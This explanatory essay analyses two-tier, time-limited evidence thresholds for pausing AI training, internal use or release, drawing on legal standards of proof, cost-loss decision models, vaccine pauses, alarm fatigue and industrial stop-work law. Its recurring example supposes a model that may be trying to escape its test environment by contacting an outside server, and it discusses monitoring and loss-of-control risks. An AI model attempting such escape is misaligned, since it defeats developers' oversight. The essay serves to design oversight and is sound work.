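# Tiered and Time-Limited Evidence Thresholds for Pausing AI Work

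## The parts of a two-tier stop

A two-tier stop is a rule that lets someone halt work briefly on weak evidence but requires stronger evidence to keep it halted. The same or similar rules exist for drug trials, share trading and industrial sites, and proposals from 2026 would extend them to artificial intelligence.

Suppose a company is training an AI model, and its monitoring system records an attempt to connect to a server outside the test environment. The model may be trying to escape, or a badly configured tool may be retrying an old address. The test that would distinguish these takes two weeks, and the training run will continue unless someone halts it today. Waiting for the result could let a dangerous process run for that whole time. But if the company halts the run whenever a log looks odd, and needs no better evidence to keep it halted, one false alarm can end the project. A two-tier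 rule lets the company halt the run today and sets in advance what it must show in two weeks to keep the run halted.

Two weeks is, if anything, quick. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a post by miclchen, quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluation methods. The post also reports that METR, an independent evaluator, got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent about three of those weeks on active testing.

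### The design choices

The halt in the example is a *provisional stop*, one ordered before the hazard is established and intended to last only until a review. The *trigger standard* is the evidence needed to start it, here perhaps a single unexplained connection attempt. The *sustaining standard* is the evidence needed to keep it in force after its first deadline, and in a two-tier rule it is higher. The company might need test results showing that the model was more likely than not trying to get out.

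The *length* is how long the stop can run on the trigger evidence alone, and the *review deadline* is the date by which someone must decide whether it continues. The two often coincide, though a rule could put the review on day ten of a fourteen-day stop. The length has to allow enough time for the tests. If a stop runs out after one week and the test needs two, the reviewers will have only the log entry that triggered the stop, and it will lapse whether or not the model is dangerous.

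It also matters when the clock starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed wait before a developer may use a new version of a model internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start when the developer files a hash of that version (a short fingerprint of its exact contents) with an auditor, so the start date would be hard to dispute. It would last 10 days at first and might rise to 90. A jump in capability triggers the wait, whether or not anyone has seen a sign of danger, so it is not a two-tier stop. One of its exceptions does have two tiers, but they allow use rather than stop it. In an emergency, the auditor can clear a named version early, and a higher body later confirms or revokes the clearance.

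The *default at expiry* determines whether work resumes or stays stopped if the deadline passes with no decision. The *burden of proof* is the duty to produce convincing evidence, and it falls either on whoever wants the stop or on whoever wants to resume. People easily confuse the two because each determines who loses when little is known. The burden matters when the reviewers meet, read the test results and remain unpersuaded. If they never meet, the default applies instead, so a rule that places the burden on those who want the stop could still leave the work halted for months.

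A *renewal rule* is the condition for extending or repeating a stop, such as new evidence or a fresh finding. Without one, the company's safety team could order one two-week stop after another, citing the same log entry each time, without anyone ever applying the sustaining standard.

A *release condition* is a stated fact or repair that ends the stop. When OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026, it made the end of the pause depend on a confirmed repair of its network controls and further adversarial testing, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). A stop with release conditions and no review deadline lasts as long as the repair takes, and nobody has to prove a hazard to prolong it.

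The remaining choice is *scope*, the work that the stop covers. The company in the example could halt the one run, every run in the same test environment, or all work with the model.

### How much evidence is enough

Lawyers already have names for different amounts of evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) lists the American standards in order, starting with the hunch, which falls below the lowest standard. The US Supreme Court has held that a hunch is not enough to justify even a brief police stop.

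*Reasonable suspicion* requires specific facts that a person can put into words, and rational inferences from them. It is enough for an officer to pull over a car or pat down someone's outer clothing. *Reasonable grounds to believe* requires more than suspicion but less than a balance of probabilities; a Canadian immigration judgment on the website of the Federal Court of Appeal describes it as "a serious possibility based on credible and trustworthy evidence". American *probable cause*, the standard for an arrest, is roughly as strict. *Preponderance of the evidence*, the American name for the balance of probabilities, requires that a fact be more than 50 percent likely. *Clear and convincing evidence* requires that the fact be highly probable, and American courts use it where a mistake would be grave, such as before ending a parent's rights over a child. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt,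 the standard for a criminal conviction, is stricter than all of these.

Courts define the standards in words. *Legal Standards By The Numbers (2016)* reports a survey that asked 124 American trial judges to express them as percentages.

| Standard | Judges' average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 42.1% | 22.5 |
| Probable cause | 49.7% | 16.6 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 54.4% | 5.4 |
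| Clear and convincing evidence | 73.4% | 10.6 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90.1% | 7.0 |

The judges came from training conferences and were not a random sample, and the Supreme Court has said that nobody can reduce probable cause to a percentage. Still, the right-hand column should worry anyone drafting a two-tier rule, because experienced judges disagree most about the low standards, where a trigger would normally be set. One judge could put reasonable suspicion at 20 percent and another at 64 percent, and both would be within one standard deviation of the average. A drafter can avoid some of this disagreement by naming an event, such as any connection to an outside server, instead of using the word "reasonable."

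The judges also barely distinguished probable cause from preponderance, although these are different legal standards. A rule that started a stop on reasonable grounds and sustained it on a preponderance would formally have two tiers, but if its reviewers thought as these judges did, the tiers would differ by about five percentage points.

### "Cannot rule it out"

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a common-sense standard that does not fit on this ladder. When the company's monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

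Each of the legal standards requires evidence that points towards the feared outcome. A team can meet the "cannot rule it out" standard even without such evidence, for example because a log is corrupted, a specialist is absent, or nobody has built the necessary test. If two companies received the same alert, the one with the poorer instruments would be stopped for longer. That may be the right result, and it gives a company that wants to resume work a reason to build better tests, but it gives no such reason to anyone who wants the stop to continue.

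Under OpenAI's rule, ignorance alone cannot start a pause, because the monitoring system must first have flagged a likely violation. If the teams don't know whether the flag is right, they can't dismiss it. If the trigger required more evidence, the teams would rarely have time to gather it in half an hour.

The same words would be far harsher as a sustaining standard. OpenAI concedes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate everything a model will do. A stop that lasts until someone conclusively rules out the hazard might therefore never end. The standard would in effect shift the burden of proof to whoever wants to resume work and require near certainty.

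A rule can move the burden without going that far. Suppose the standard is clear and convincing evidence, which the judges put at about 73 percent on average. If those who want the stop must prove the hazard, the stop ends unless the chance of a hazard reaches 73 percent. If those who want to resume must prove safety, the stop continues as long as that chance is above 27 percent. At the preponderance standard, moving the burden changes almost nothing except who wins a tie.

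OpenAI has leaned towards putting the burden on those who want to proceed. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. For now, the company only aspires to make these documents full safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk.

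### Severity and certainty

Anyone deciding whether to stop work has to judge how bad the feared harm would be and how sure they are that it will happen. People often blur the two in everyday language. The "serious possibility" in the Canadian test refers to likelihood, "serious harm" refers to severity, and "serious risk" could refer to either.

A rule can have tiers of severity, as in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until the company has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold during development, OpenAI requires safeguards at that stage too, whether or not it plans to release the model. A model moves from High to Critical only if its capabilities become more dangerous, not if the evidence that it is at High gets stronger.

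A rule can instead have tiers of certainty while holding the feared harm constant, as a two-tier stop does. OpenAI's experience with its model Astra in 2026 shows certainty changing while severity stays the same. In August, the company said that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI believed that Astra did meet it, meaning that with the right tools and access the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI had already imposed its strictest security requirements on work with Astra in August, when it had only preliminary evidence, so in practice it applied a low standard of certainty to a high tier of severity.

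A developer can be certain that a model has a capability without being certain that it will cause harm. OpenAI could be sure that Astra can break into a well-defended system and still not know whether it ever would. Similarly, the company in the opening example may know that its model contacted an outside server but not what the model would have done next. A sustaining standard therefore has to specify what the evidence must establish. A rule that requires a "preponderance of the evidence" must also say what that evidence has to show, such as that the model deliberately tried to leave its environment, or the much harder claim that a further attempt would cause damage.

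The Congressional Research Service explains that in American criminal law, the government generally needs less proof for a lighter intrusion on a person's liberty, which is why a pat-down requires less than an arrest. In AI work, the counterpart to the intrusion is the loss caused by the stop, and the numerical case for letting a short stop begin on weak evidence depends on how large that loss is.

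### What a stop can interrupt

That cost depends heavily on scope. A stop can apply to a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time, during training, internal use or release. During training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Stopping then delays the finished model and leaves expensive computers idle until the developer finds other work for them. In internal use, also called internal deployment, the company's own staff run the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers increasingly using their most capable models this way to automate AI research. Stopping internal use slows the company's engineers, including its safety researchers, and so delays later models too. Stopping a release costs the developer sales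 and keeps the product from the public, but work inside the company can continue.

A stop on release alone can miss the danger. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that staff often work with versions that have fewer safeguards than the public product and more powers, such as running code and launching training runs. Some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model may arise during this internal use, long before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back a release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Even if all three stop, someone could steal the stored weights of a powerful model that nobody is running, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points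 out.

A stop's scope can also be too wide. If the company in the example forbids all use of its model for two weeks, it also forbids the test meant to settle the question. annawang's proposal avoids this by exempting safety testing from the wait. A provisional stop needs a similar exemption, limited to tests run in an environment without the suspected fault.

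## Why a short stop may need less evidence

Whether a shorter stop needs less evidence depends on how quickly the disruption and the protection each grow as the stop gets longer. People often defend a low evidence threshold because a short stop causes little disruption, but a short stop also prevents less harm than a long one, since it protects people for fewer days.

### The threshold

Weather forecasters use a simple version of the calculation. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's shepherd boy. If running to help costs the villagers C and a wolf attack on an unguarded flock costs them L, they should run whenever the probability of a wolf is above C/L. Six villagers who each lose an hour's work at $10 lose $60, and a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. So the boy should cry out whenever the probability of a wolf is above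 10 percent, even though up to nine in ten of his cries might then be false.

For a stop, let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, C(d) the cost of stopping for *d* days, and D(d) the loss that the stop averts in that time if the hazard is real. Stopping may also produce information that the company could not get otherwise, and V is the value of that information. Stopping pays when

*p* × D(d) + V > C(d)

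which means that *p* must be higher than

(C(d) − V) / D(d)

If V is larger than C(d), the threshold is below zero, so the stop is worthwhile even without any sign of danger, as a routine inspection is.

D(d) should include only harm that the stop prevents, not harm it postpones. A company that halts a dangerous training run for two weeks, learns nothing and restarts the same run has prevented very little harm.

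### When length changes the threshold

A stop does not need less evidence just because it is short. Suppose that V is zero, that each day of stopping costs $1 million, and that each day averts $50 million of harm if the hazard is real. The threshold is 1/50, or 2 percent, for a one-day stop and 90/4,500, also 2 percent, for a ninety-day stop. Anyone who would refuse the ninety-day stop at a probability of 1 percent should therefore refuse the one-day stop too.

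A short stop may need less evidence than a long one if a company's losses grow faster than the length of the stop. A company can usually find other work for its engineers and computers for a few days, while a stop of several months may lose it customers or its lead over a rival. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of slowing AI development, Gan (2026) rules out any policy that delays a capability milestone by more than the length of that lead. Gan sets the lead at about a year, using the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader halted. A two-week stop would use up about 4 percent of it.

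The argument also works if the danger lies in the next step. Gan separates *state hazard*, which comes from operating a model of a given capability, from *step hazard*, which comes from advancing to a stronger one. Halting development suspends the step hazard but not the state hazard of existing models. If a company is about to take one risky step, such as giving a model control of its own training, a two-week stop prevents the whole step for now, and another ninety days may add little protection. The timing of a stop matters for the same reason. Gan's scenario covers 18 months of full-speed development and places three quarters of the danger in the last three months, though it rests on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. But step hazard depends on how far the technology advances, not how fast, so the company must use the time to make the step safer or decide against taking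 it.

Finally, a short stop can be worthwhile at a lower probability if the investigation requires stopping. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing. In its model, a company cannot reverse an expansion of its technology, so holding back today keeps open the option of halting later if bad news arrives. That option has value only if the company can learn something while it waits. If it can discover a problem only by scaling up, waiting delays the benefits without revealing anything. In the example of the model that contacted an outside server, V would be positive if investigators needed to freeze the machines before the run overwrote the evidence. If they could run the same test on a copy while training continued, V would be zero, though a stop would still protect the company while it waited for the result.

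However, some costs are incurred on the first day, which makes short stops harder to justify. With a one-off cost of $20 million added to the earlier figures, the one-day stop costs $21 million and needs a probability of 42 percent, while the ninety-day stop needs only 2.4 percent.

The vaccine pauses of 2021 give some idea of how much harm a short stop can do. Several European countries suspended the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine over rare blood clots, and most restarted about a week later. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* found that hesitancy rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the suspension and that the effect mostly faded after that. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* also found an increase and called it an important side effect of suspending a vaccine. Hesitancy didn't jump in the same way after the American pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. *Impact of vaccine pause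 due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* reports that hesitancy among unvaccinated people was rising by 0.7 points a day before the pause, rose by 0.4 points a day during it, and levelled off afterwards. A week's stop can therefore do harm beyond the week's delay, but the evidence doesn't show that it always does.

Once a company has paid a one-off cost, it should ignore that cost when deciding whether to continue. With the figures above, the threshold for continuing falls back to 2 percent, so the sustaining standard should be lower than the trigger standard. Kaplow (2013), in *Multistage Adjudication*, makes a similar point about lawsuits. By the end of a trial its costs are sunk, so it can make sense to require more evidence to begin a trial than to win one, although lawyers tend to assume that a case should need stronger evidence at each stage. Kaplow also finds a reason for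 standards to rise. If the cheap and informative steps come first, the early standard should be lower and the later ones higher than they would otherwise be.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The company whose model contacted an outside server considers a 14-day stop. The stop would cost 14 units and, if the model is dangerous, avert a loss of 700. With V set to zero for now, the threshold is 14/700, or 2 percent. Extending the stop by 90 days would cost another 250 and avert a loss of 1,000, so the threshold for the extension is 25 percent.

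The threshold rises because the cost per day goes from 1 to about 2.8 and the averted loss per day falls from 50 to about 11. The first change alone would have raised the threshold to about 6 percent, and the second alone to 9 percent.

Suppose that the company starts with a 5 percent probability that the hazard is real. The short stop pays, because it averts an expected loss of 35 at a cost of 14. The extension does not pay on the same evidence, since it would avert an expected loss of 50 at a cost of 250. So the company stops for two weeks and runs a test that catches 80 percent of real hazards and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless cases. Over 100 such alarms, the results would look like this:

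| | Real hazards | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Test flags a hazard, stop continues | 4 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Test finds nothing, work resumes | 1 | 85.5 | 86.5 |

Of the 13.5 flagged cases, 4 are real. A flag therefore raises the probability that a case is real from 5 percent to about 30 percent, which is enough to continue the stop. A clear result lowers the probability from 5 percent to about 1 percent.

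The rule makes plenty of mistakes. It releases one real hazard, and about 70 percent of the long stops are for nothing. It still does better than the alternatives:

| Policy for 100 alarms | Cost of stopping | Harm not averted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Stop for 14 days, then always resume | 1,400 | 5,000 | 6,400 |
| Stop for 14 days, continue only if flagged | 4,775 | 1,000 | 5,775 |
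| Stop for 104 days every time | 26,400 | 0 | 26,400 |

### What the test can change

The second and third policies differ by 625 units, so the test is worth 6.25 units per alarm. If the company can run the test only during a stop, V is 6.25 units per alarm.

V does not push the trigger below 2 percent, because V depends on the starting probability. If the company starts below 4 percent, even a flag leaves the probability under 25 percent. The company will then resume work whatever the test finds, so the test is worth nothing. Between 2 and 4 percent, the short stop is worthwhile only because of the harm it averts while it lasts. If the company starts above 60 percent, even a clear result would not bring the probability below 25 percent, so the stop would continue anyway.

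Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, worked out the same two limits for doctors. A doctor should neither test nor treat below a "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above a "test-treatment" threshold. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

The limits of 4 and 60 percent assume that the test gives a yes or no. Many tests instead give a score, and someone chooses the cut-off. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that ignoring this choice leads to too little testing, because the best cut-off varies with the starting probability. A company with a starting probability of 3 percent could count only the most alarming scores as flags, and its test might then be worth running after all.

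A drafter who sets the sustaining standard without considering the available test can make that test useless. In the example, extending a stop is worthwhile once the probability of a real hazard reaches 25 percent, well below the 42 percent that surveyed American judges on average attached to reasonable suspicion. If the rule instead required a preponderance of the evidence, every stop would end after two weeks and all five real hazards would go ahead, because a flag raises the probability only to 30 percent. A second, independent test with the same error rates would raise the probability to about 77 percent for a case flagged twice, if there were time to run it.

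### How people respond to a low bar

The argument so far assumes that the alarms don't depend on the stopping rule, but people change their behaviour when they know what will trigger a stop. In *Optimal Multistage Adjudication*, Kaplow (2017) describes deciding when to continue a legal case as related to the standard value-of-information problem but much more complex, because the rules also deter harmful acts and discourage useful ones.

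One likely response is *alarm fatigue*, in which people who hear too many false alarms stop reacting. In the example, 95 of every 100 stops are false alarms. Hospitals have trouble even with a better ratio. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, staff need to act on fewer than 23 percent of intensive-care alarms. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and linked alarm fatigue to late responses and to staff switching alarms off. In research cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93 percent of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

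Studies of weather warnings disagree about how strong the effect is. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that, for American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. In an experiment on salting icy roads, reported in Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), participants followed advice less often when the share of false alarms rose from 64 to 68 percent, though the effect was moderate. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents of the south-eastern United States took shelter. Residents did not know the true share and thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Engineers whose own work keeps stopping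 would know their share of false alarms very well, so the hospital evidence is probably the better guide.

The obvious remedy is a higher trigger. In Roulston and Smith's model, when people comply less as false alarms become more common, the best threshold rises above C/L. In one version, it rises from close to zero to about 58 percent. But if confident forecasts are rare and people have little patience with false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5 percent of the expected cost. A compulsory stop also relies less on goodwill than a tornado warning does, since engineers can't simply ignore it, though they can still make the monitor less sensitive. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell recommends setting an alarm at a level to which people will respond and which still gives them enough time to act.

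People can also misuse a low bar. A rival might file complaints to delay a launch, or opponents of a project inside the company might report every odd log entry. Suppose they add 100 baseless alarms to the original 100. Each one causes a loss of 14 units, and if the reviewers cannot tell them apart from the others, the starting probability that an alarm is real falls from 5 to 2.5 percent. A flag then raises it to only about 17 percent, and the company releases all five real hazards.

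The second tier gives partial protection against strategic stops. Kaplow considers "strike suits", lawsuits with little merit that impose costs on the other side. Dividing a case into smaller steps can discourage these suits, because their weakness shows early, or encourage them, because the first step becomes easier to pass. Dividing the decision to stop work into tiers can have the same two effects on strategic stops. A rival who wants a delay of several months will probably fail at the review, but one who needs only two weeks will already have it by then. A rule can make this harder by requiring a recorded event to trigger a stop and by limiting who may invoke one. Repeated renewal on the same evidence needs a separate rule.

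The most serious objection to the worked example is that reviewers may be reluctant to restart work. They will be blamed if they release a real hazard, but probably no one will find out if they prolong a false alarm, because nothing happens. In the example, the reviewers should release 86.5 of the 100 stops. If they prolonged more than about 13 percent of those out of caution, the company would have been better off never stopping.

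The European vaccine regulators show that officials can restart quickly. But they had millions of people waiting for doses, and *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* notes that the British regulator had reported clots in fewer than one in a million vaccinated people. A reviewer of an AI stop may have neither that pressure nor such clear figures. Letting work resume by default at the deadline helps, because nobody has to approve the restart, but it also lets hazardous work resume when a review runs late.

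A firm deadline is also dangerous because it pressures reviewers to find no problems. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) examined drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. Almost 19 percent came in December, more than double the average for other months, and approvals also bunched at month-ends and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these rushes had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths. These deadlines were informal, but earlier American research found the same pattern before formal ones. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that other studies question that earlier result.

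Rushing the test in the worked example could easily make it useless. If it caught less than about 63 percent of real hazards, instead of 80 percent, a flag would no longer raise the probability of a real hazard to 25 percent, and every stop would lapse.

Reviewers under pressure can also change what counts as a warning. In 1990, Paté-Cornell and a colleague estimated that tile failures would destroy a space shuttle about once in 1,000 flights, treating poorly bonded tiles as the warning sign. NASA thought this risk was too high. Its contractor instead counted tiles lost in flight. Only one had been lost, and the estimate fell to one in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, the estimate returned to about one in 1,000. A company can guard against this by writing down, on the day a stop begins, which test it will run and which result will keep the stop in force. Cohen and colleagues suggest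 a "holding tank" for drugs, in which regulators would review some rushed approvals again before making them final. A company could likewise recheck any stop it lifted in the last days before the deadline.

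## Hold points, work refusals and withdrawal orders in industry

Industrial safety law lets many people stop work before anyone has proved a hazard, but it seldom sets a date for the stop to end. Nuclear construction crews stop at points marked in their plans, workers in Ontario can refuse a dangerous task, and American mine inspectors can order miners out. None of these stops has a fixed length. Outside mining, American inspectors need a court order to stop work, and the order expires after five days if the court issued it without notifying the employer first.

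### Hold points

A hold point is a step in a work plan that a crew may not pass until a named person has inspected the work and released it. The American nuclear version is in Criterion X of Appendix B to the reactor licensing rules, which the US government publishes online in the eCFR.

Suppose a crew is building a wall at a nuclear plant. The concrete will hide the steel bars inside the wall, so the plan marks a hold point before the pour. The crew ties the bars and stops. The company's designated representative, who cannot be one of the people who tied the bars, compares them with the drawings and with acceptance criteria the company wrote beforehand. If the bars pass, the representative consents and the crew pours. If they fail, other parts of Appendix B require the company to keep anyone from using them by mistake, and then to decide whether to accept, reject, repair or rework them.

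A hold point has no trigger standard, because work stops there whether or not anyone suspects a fault. It has no review deadline either, so if the representative is away for a week, work on the wall is delayed for a week. Whoever wants to continue bears the burden of proof, but they only have to show that the work meets the acceptance criteria. Here that means showing that the bars match the drawings, which is much easier than showing that the plant is safe.

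A hold point is most useful just before a step that hides the evidence or is expensive to undo. The delay costs the company less than a surprise stop because it can book the inspector in advance. OpenAI's staged reviews of its models, described in a later section, follow a similar design.

Criterion X requires the documents to show where the mandatory hold points are, but it does not list which steps need one. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has an almost identical rule for storing spent fuel. Under both rules, the person who releases the work represents the company rather than the government, so the protection depends on planners marking the right steps and on that representative being willing to delay the schedule.

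Even a good plan covers only the dangers its planners foresaw, so someone on site needs the power to stop work if something looks wrong between two marked steps.

### Ontario's two-stage refusal

Section 43 of Ontario's Occupational Health and Safety Act gives individual workers the right to refuse unsafe work. The Government of Ontario's *The right to refuse work* sets out the procedure, and an invented case illustrates it.

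A worker at a metal press hears the guard rattling and thinks it could fail. She may stop if she has "reason to believe" that the press is likely to endanger her or another worker. She must immediately tell her supervisor why she stopped, then wait in a safe place near the machine. The labour ministry considers her still at work during this first stage and entitled to her normal pay. The employer may not punish her for using the procedure.

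The supervisor must investigate at once, with the worker and a worker representative present. If the supervisor tightens a bolt and says the press is safe, and the worker agrees, she goes back to work and nobody has to notify the government.

If she disagrees, she may continue to refuse only if she has "reasonable grounds" to believe that the danger remains. Someone from either side must then call a government inspector. "Reason to believe" and "reasonable grounds" sound so alike that a factory worker could hardly be expected to tell them apart, but her information has clearly changed. She has now watched the supervisor tighten the bolt and heard his explanation, so her grounds for refusing must still hold in light of both.

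While they wait for the inspector, the employer can give her other reasonable work and ask a colleague to run the press. Someone must first tell the colleague, in front of a worker representative, about the refusal and the reasons for it. The colleague has the same right to refuse, but if he is willing, the press starts again.

The inspector consults both sides and decides in writing whether the press is likely to endanger the worker or anyone else. If it is, the inspector will typically order the employer to fix the hazard; otherwise, the ministry expects the worker to return to the press.

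This procedure has the rising standards of a two-tier stop but no time limit, so each stage lasts as long as the investigation takes. If the inspector needs three days, the worker stays away from the press for three days, but someone else may run it during that time. A slow inspection is therefore fairly harmless to both sides, which may explain why Ontario can accept such a low threshold for a refusal.

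The arrangement works because the risk the colleague accepts is mostly to himself. It would work badly for a hazard that threatens other people. An engineer who refused to continue a suspicious AI training run would protect nobody if the company could assign the run to another engineer.

Ontario requires more before anyone can stop the press itself. Normally, two certified members of the workplace's health and safety committee, one representing the workers and one the employer, must agree that someone is breaking the safety law, that the breach endangers a worker, and that delay in dealing with it may seriously endanger a worker. The employer must then stop the work immediately, and only those two members or a government inspector can cancel the stop. If the two members disagree, either can call the inspector. A labour tribunal can allow a single certified member to stop work at an employer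 where the joint procedure does not protect workers well enough. It can also revoke the certification of members who use the power recklessly or in bad faith.

So in Ontario the evidence needed depends on how much work stops, not on how long it stops for.

### How often refusals succeed

Work refusals are rare in normal times. Ontario averaged fewer than four a week in January and February 2020, according to a summary of the Toronto Star's *Many Ontario workers are trying to refuse work due to COVID-19 fears* (2020). Manitoba recorded 10 between April 2024 and 19 January 2025, according to the Government of Manitoba's *Workplace Enforcement Activity*. Manitoba's inspectors issued 346 stop-work orders in the same period. Ontario's inspectors issued 4,319 stop-work orders in 2015–16, about 5 percent of all their orders, according to the Government of Ontario.

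The official counts probably miss many refusals, because a supervisor can settle one without calling the ministry. Still, the counts don't show workers using a low evidence threshold to halt work on a large scale.

The pandemic put the procedure under much more strain, and the hazard was invisible. Refusals in Ontario reached 83 in one week of March 2020. The Star found that the ministry had upheld none of the first 213. By June there had been 278 refusals, and the ministry had denied 277 of them, according to *Majority of Canadians’ Work Refusal Claims Being Denied Amid COVID-19*, an article on a law firm's website.

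This does not show that 277 of the 278 workplaces were safe. The ministry told PressProgress that a hazard must be present at the time of the refusal, and that in some cases COVID-19 had not been present in the workplace. Early in the pandemic, workers could rarely know whether it was present, so the ministry may have required more evidence than any test available to them could provide.

The nearly uniform result has other explanations. The ministry told Global News that a large portion of the refusals came from workers with limited rights to refuse. Ontario restricts the right for police officers, firefighters, prison staff and many health care workers because their refusal could endanger other people. The Star also reported that the ministry had set up an internal committee to oversee its inspectors' enforcement during the pandemic, so the result may reflect a central policy more than separate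 judgments in 278 cases.

The ministry treated work refusals that did not meet its criteria as complaints, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *When the requirements are not met*. A complaint can lead to an inspection, but the worker has no right to stay away from the task in the meantime. COVID-19 complaints of all kinds rose from 14 in February to 1,937 in April, and the ministry issued 23 stop-work orders related to the disease.

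### Orders from the US government

American law gives mine inspectors more power than inspectors of other workplaces. In the U.S. Code, section 107 of the Mine Act covers imminent dangers, and section 103(k), under *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping*, covers accidents. For most other workplaces, the relevant law is section 13 of the OSH Act, reproduced in *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers* by OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency.

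| Power | Who stops the work | What must exist first | What ends the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Act, section 107(a) | A mine inspector | An imminent danger | A finding that the danger and its causes are gone |
| Mine Act, section 103(k) | A mine inspector at the site | An accident | The agency ends the order; the operator needs approval for its plan to return to normal |
| OSH Act, section 13 | A federal court, at the government's request | A danger that could kill or seriously harm someone before ordinary enforcement could remove it | Five days at most if the employer had no notice; otherwise the order can last until the enforcement case ends |

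An inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected area except certain people, such as those needed to fix the problem. The inspector must also describe the danger in writing. Because the inspector must find the danger before issuing the order, and there is no deadline for a second decision, the order is not provisional in the sense of a two-tier stop.

The Mine Act also sets a slower procedure for some dangers that are not yet imminent. If existing technology cannot remove a dangerous condition, and nobody can give reasonable assurance that it will not become an imminent danger, the inspector issues a notice. The government then investigates and offers a public hearing if any interested party asks for one. The Secretary of Labor can order people out only after these steps. Work can continue during the investigation, whereas a two-tier rule would stop it at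 that stage, when the evidence is weakest.

A mine operator has 30 days to challenge an imminent-danger order before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal. The commission must offer a prompt hearing, but neither it nor a court may suspend the order in the meantime. The miners' representative can also challenge a decision to lift an order, which is useful because most review procedures help only the people who want to resume work.

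The commission sometimes sides with the operator. In a Colorado coal mine case, the FMSHRC (1991) agreed with a judge that methane above 1.5 percent in one tunnel was not an imminent danger, partly because the gas had not reached an explosive level. In a Utah case two months later, the FMSHRC (1991) cancelled an order over poor visibility because the government had not proved an impending threat. Two cases cannot show how often inspectors are wrong, particularly since operators are more likely to contest orders they expect to defeat.

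### An accident order in Illinois

After a mine accident, the inspector may issue whatever orders seem appropriate for people's safety, without having to show that the mine is still dangerous. Although the trigger is an event, people can still disagree about whether it happened.

On 24 February 2018, a miner at an M-Class Mining coal mine felt dizzy and later had chest pains. At about 6:50 p.m., a hospital doctor told the police that the miner had carbon monoxide poisoning and recommended shutting the mine. The police called the Mine Safety and Health Administration, whose inspector arrived at 10:43 p.m. and closed the affected area 12 minutes later. This timeline comes from the 2020 majority decision by Rajkovich, Young and Althen of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission in *Secretary of Labor v. M-Class Mining, LLC*.

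The inspector checked the gas monitor records, then went underground with his own detector and found no raised level of carbon monoxide. He had reopened the area by 1:25 a.m., two and a half hours after closing it. He also ran a diesel air compressor that had been working near the miner, and found nothing there.

On 26 February he took the compressor out of service anyway. It was the only thing in the area that the miner did not regularly work around, although the dizziness had begun before anyone switched it on. Interviews with the miner and his colleagues produced no evidence of a leak. MSHA then wanted an agreed plan to prevent exposure to the gas before it would end the order, and rejected the company's first proposal. The company filed a challenge on 15 March. MSHA returned the compressor on 4 April, after 37 days, without an agreed plan.

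Accounts differ on what MSHA did in those weeks. The later appeals court opinion, *Secretary of Labor v. M-Class Mining, LLC* (Henderson, 2021), describes six weeks of examination and testing that found no fault. Rajkovich and colleagues saw no evidence in the record that MSHA had tested the compressor after taking it out of service.

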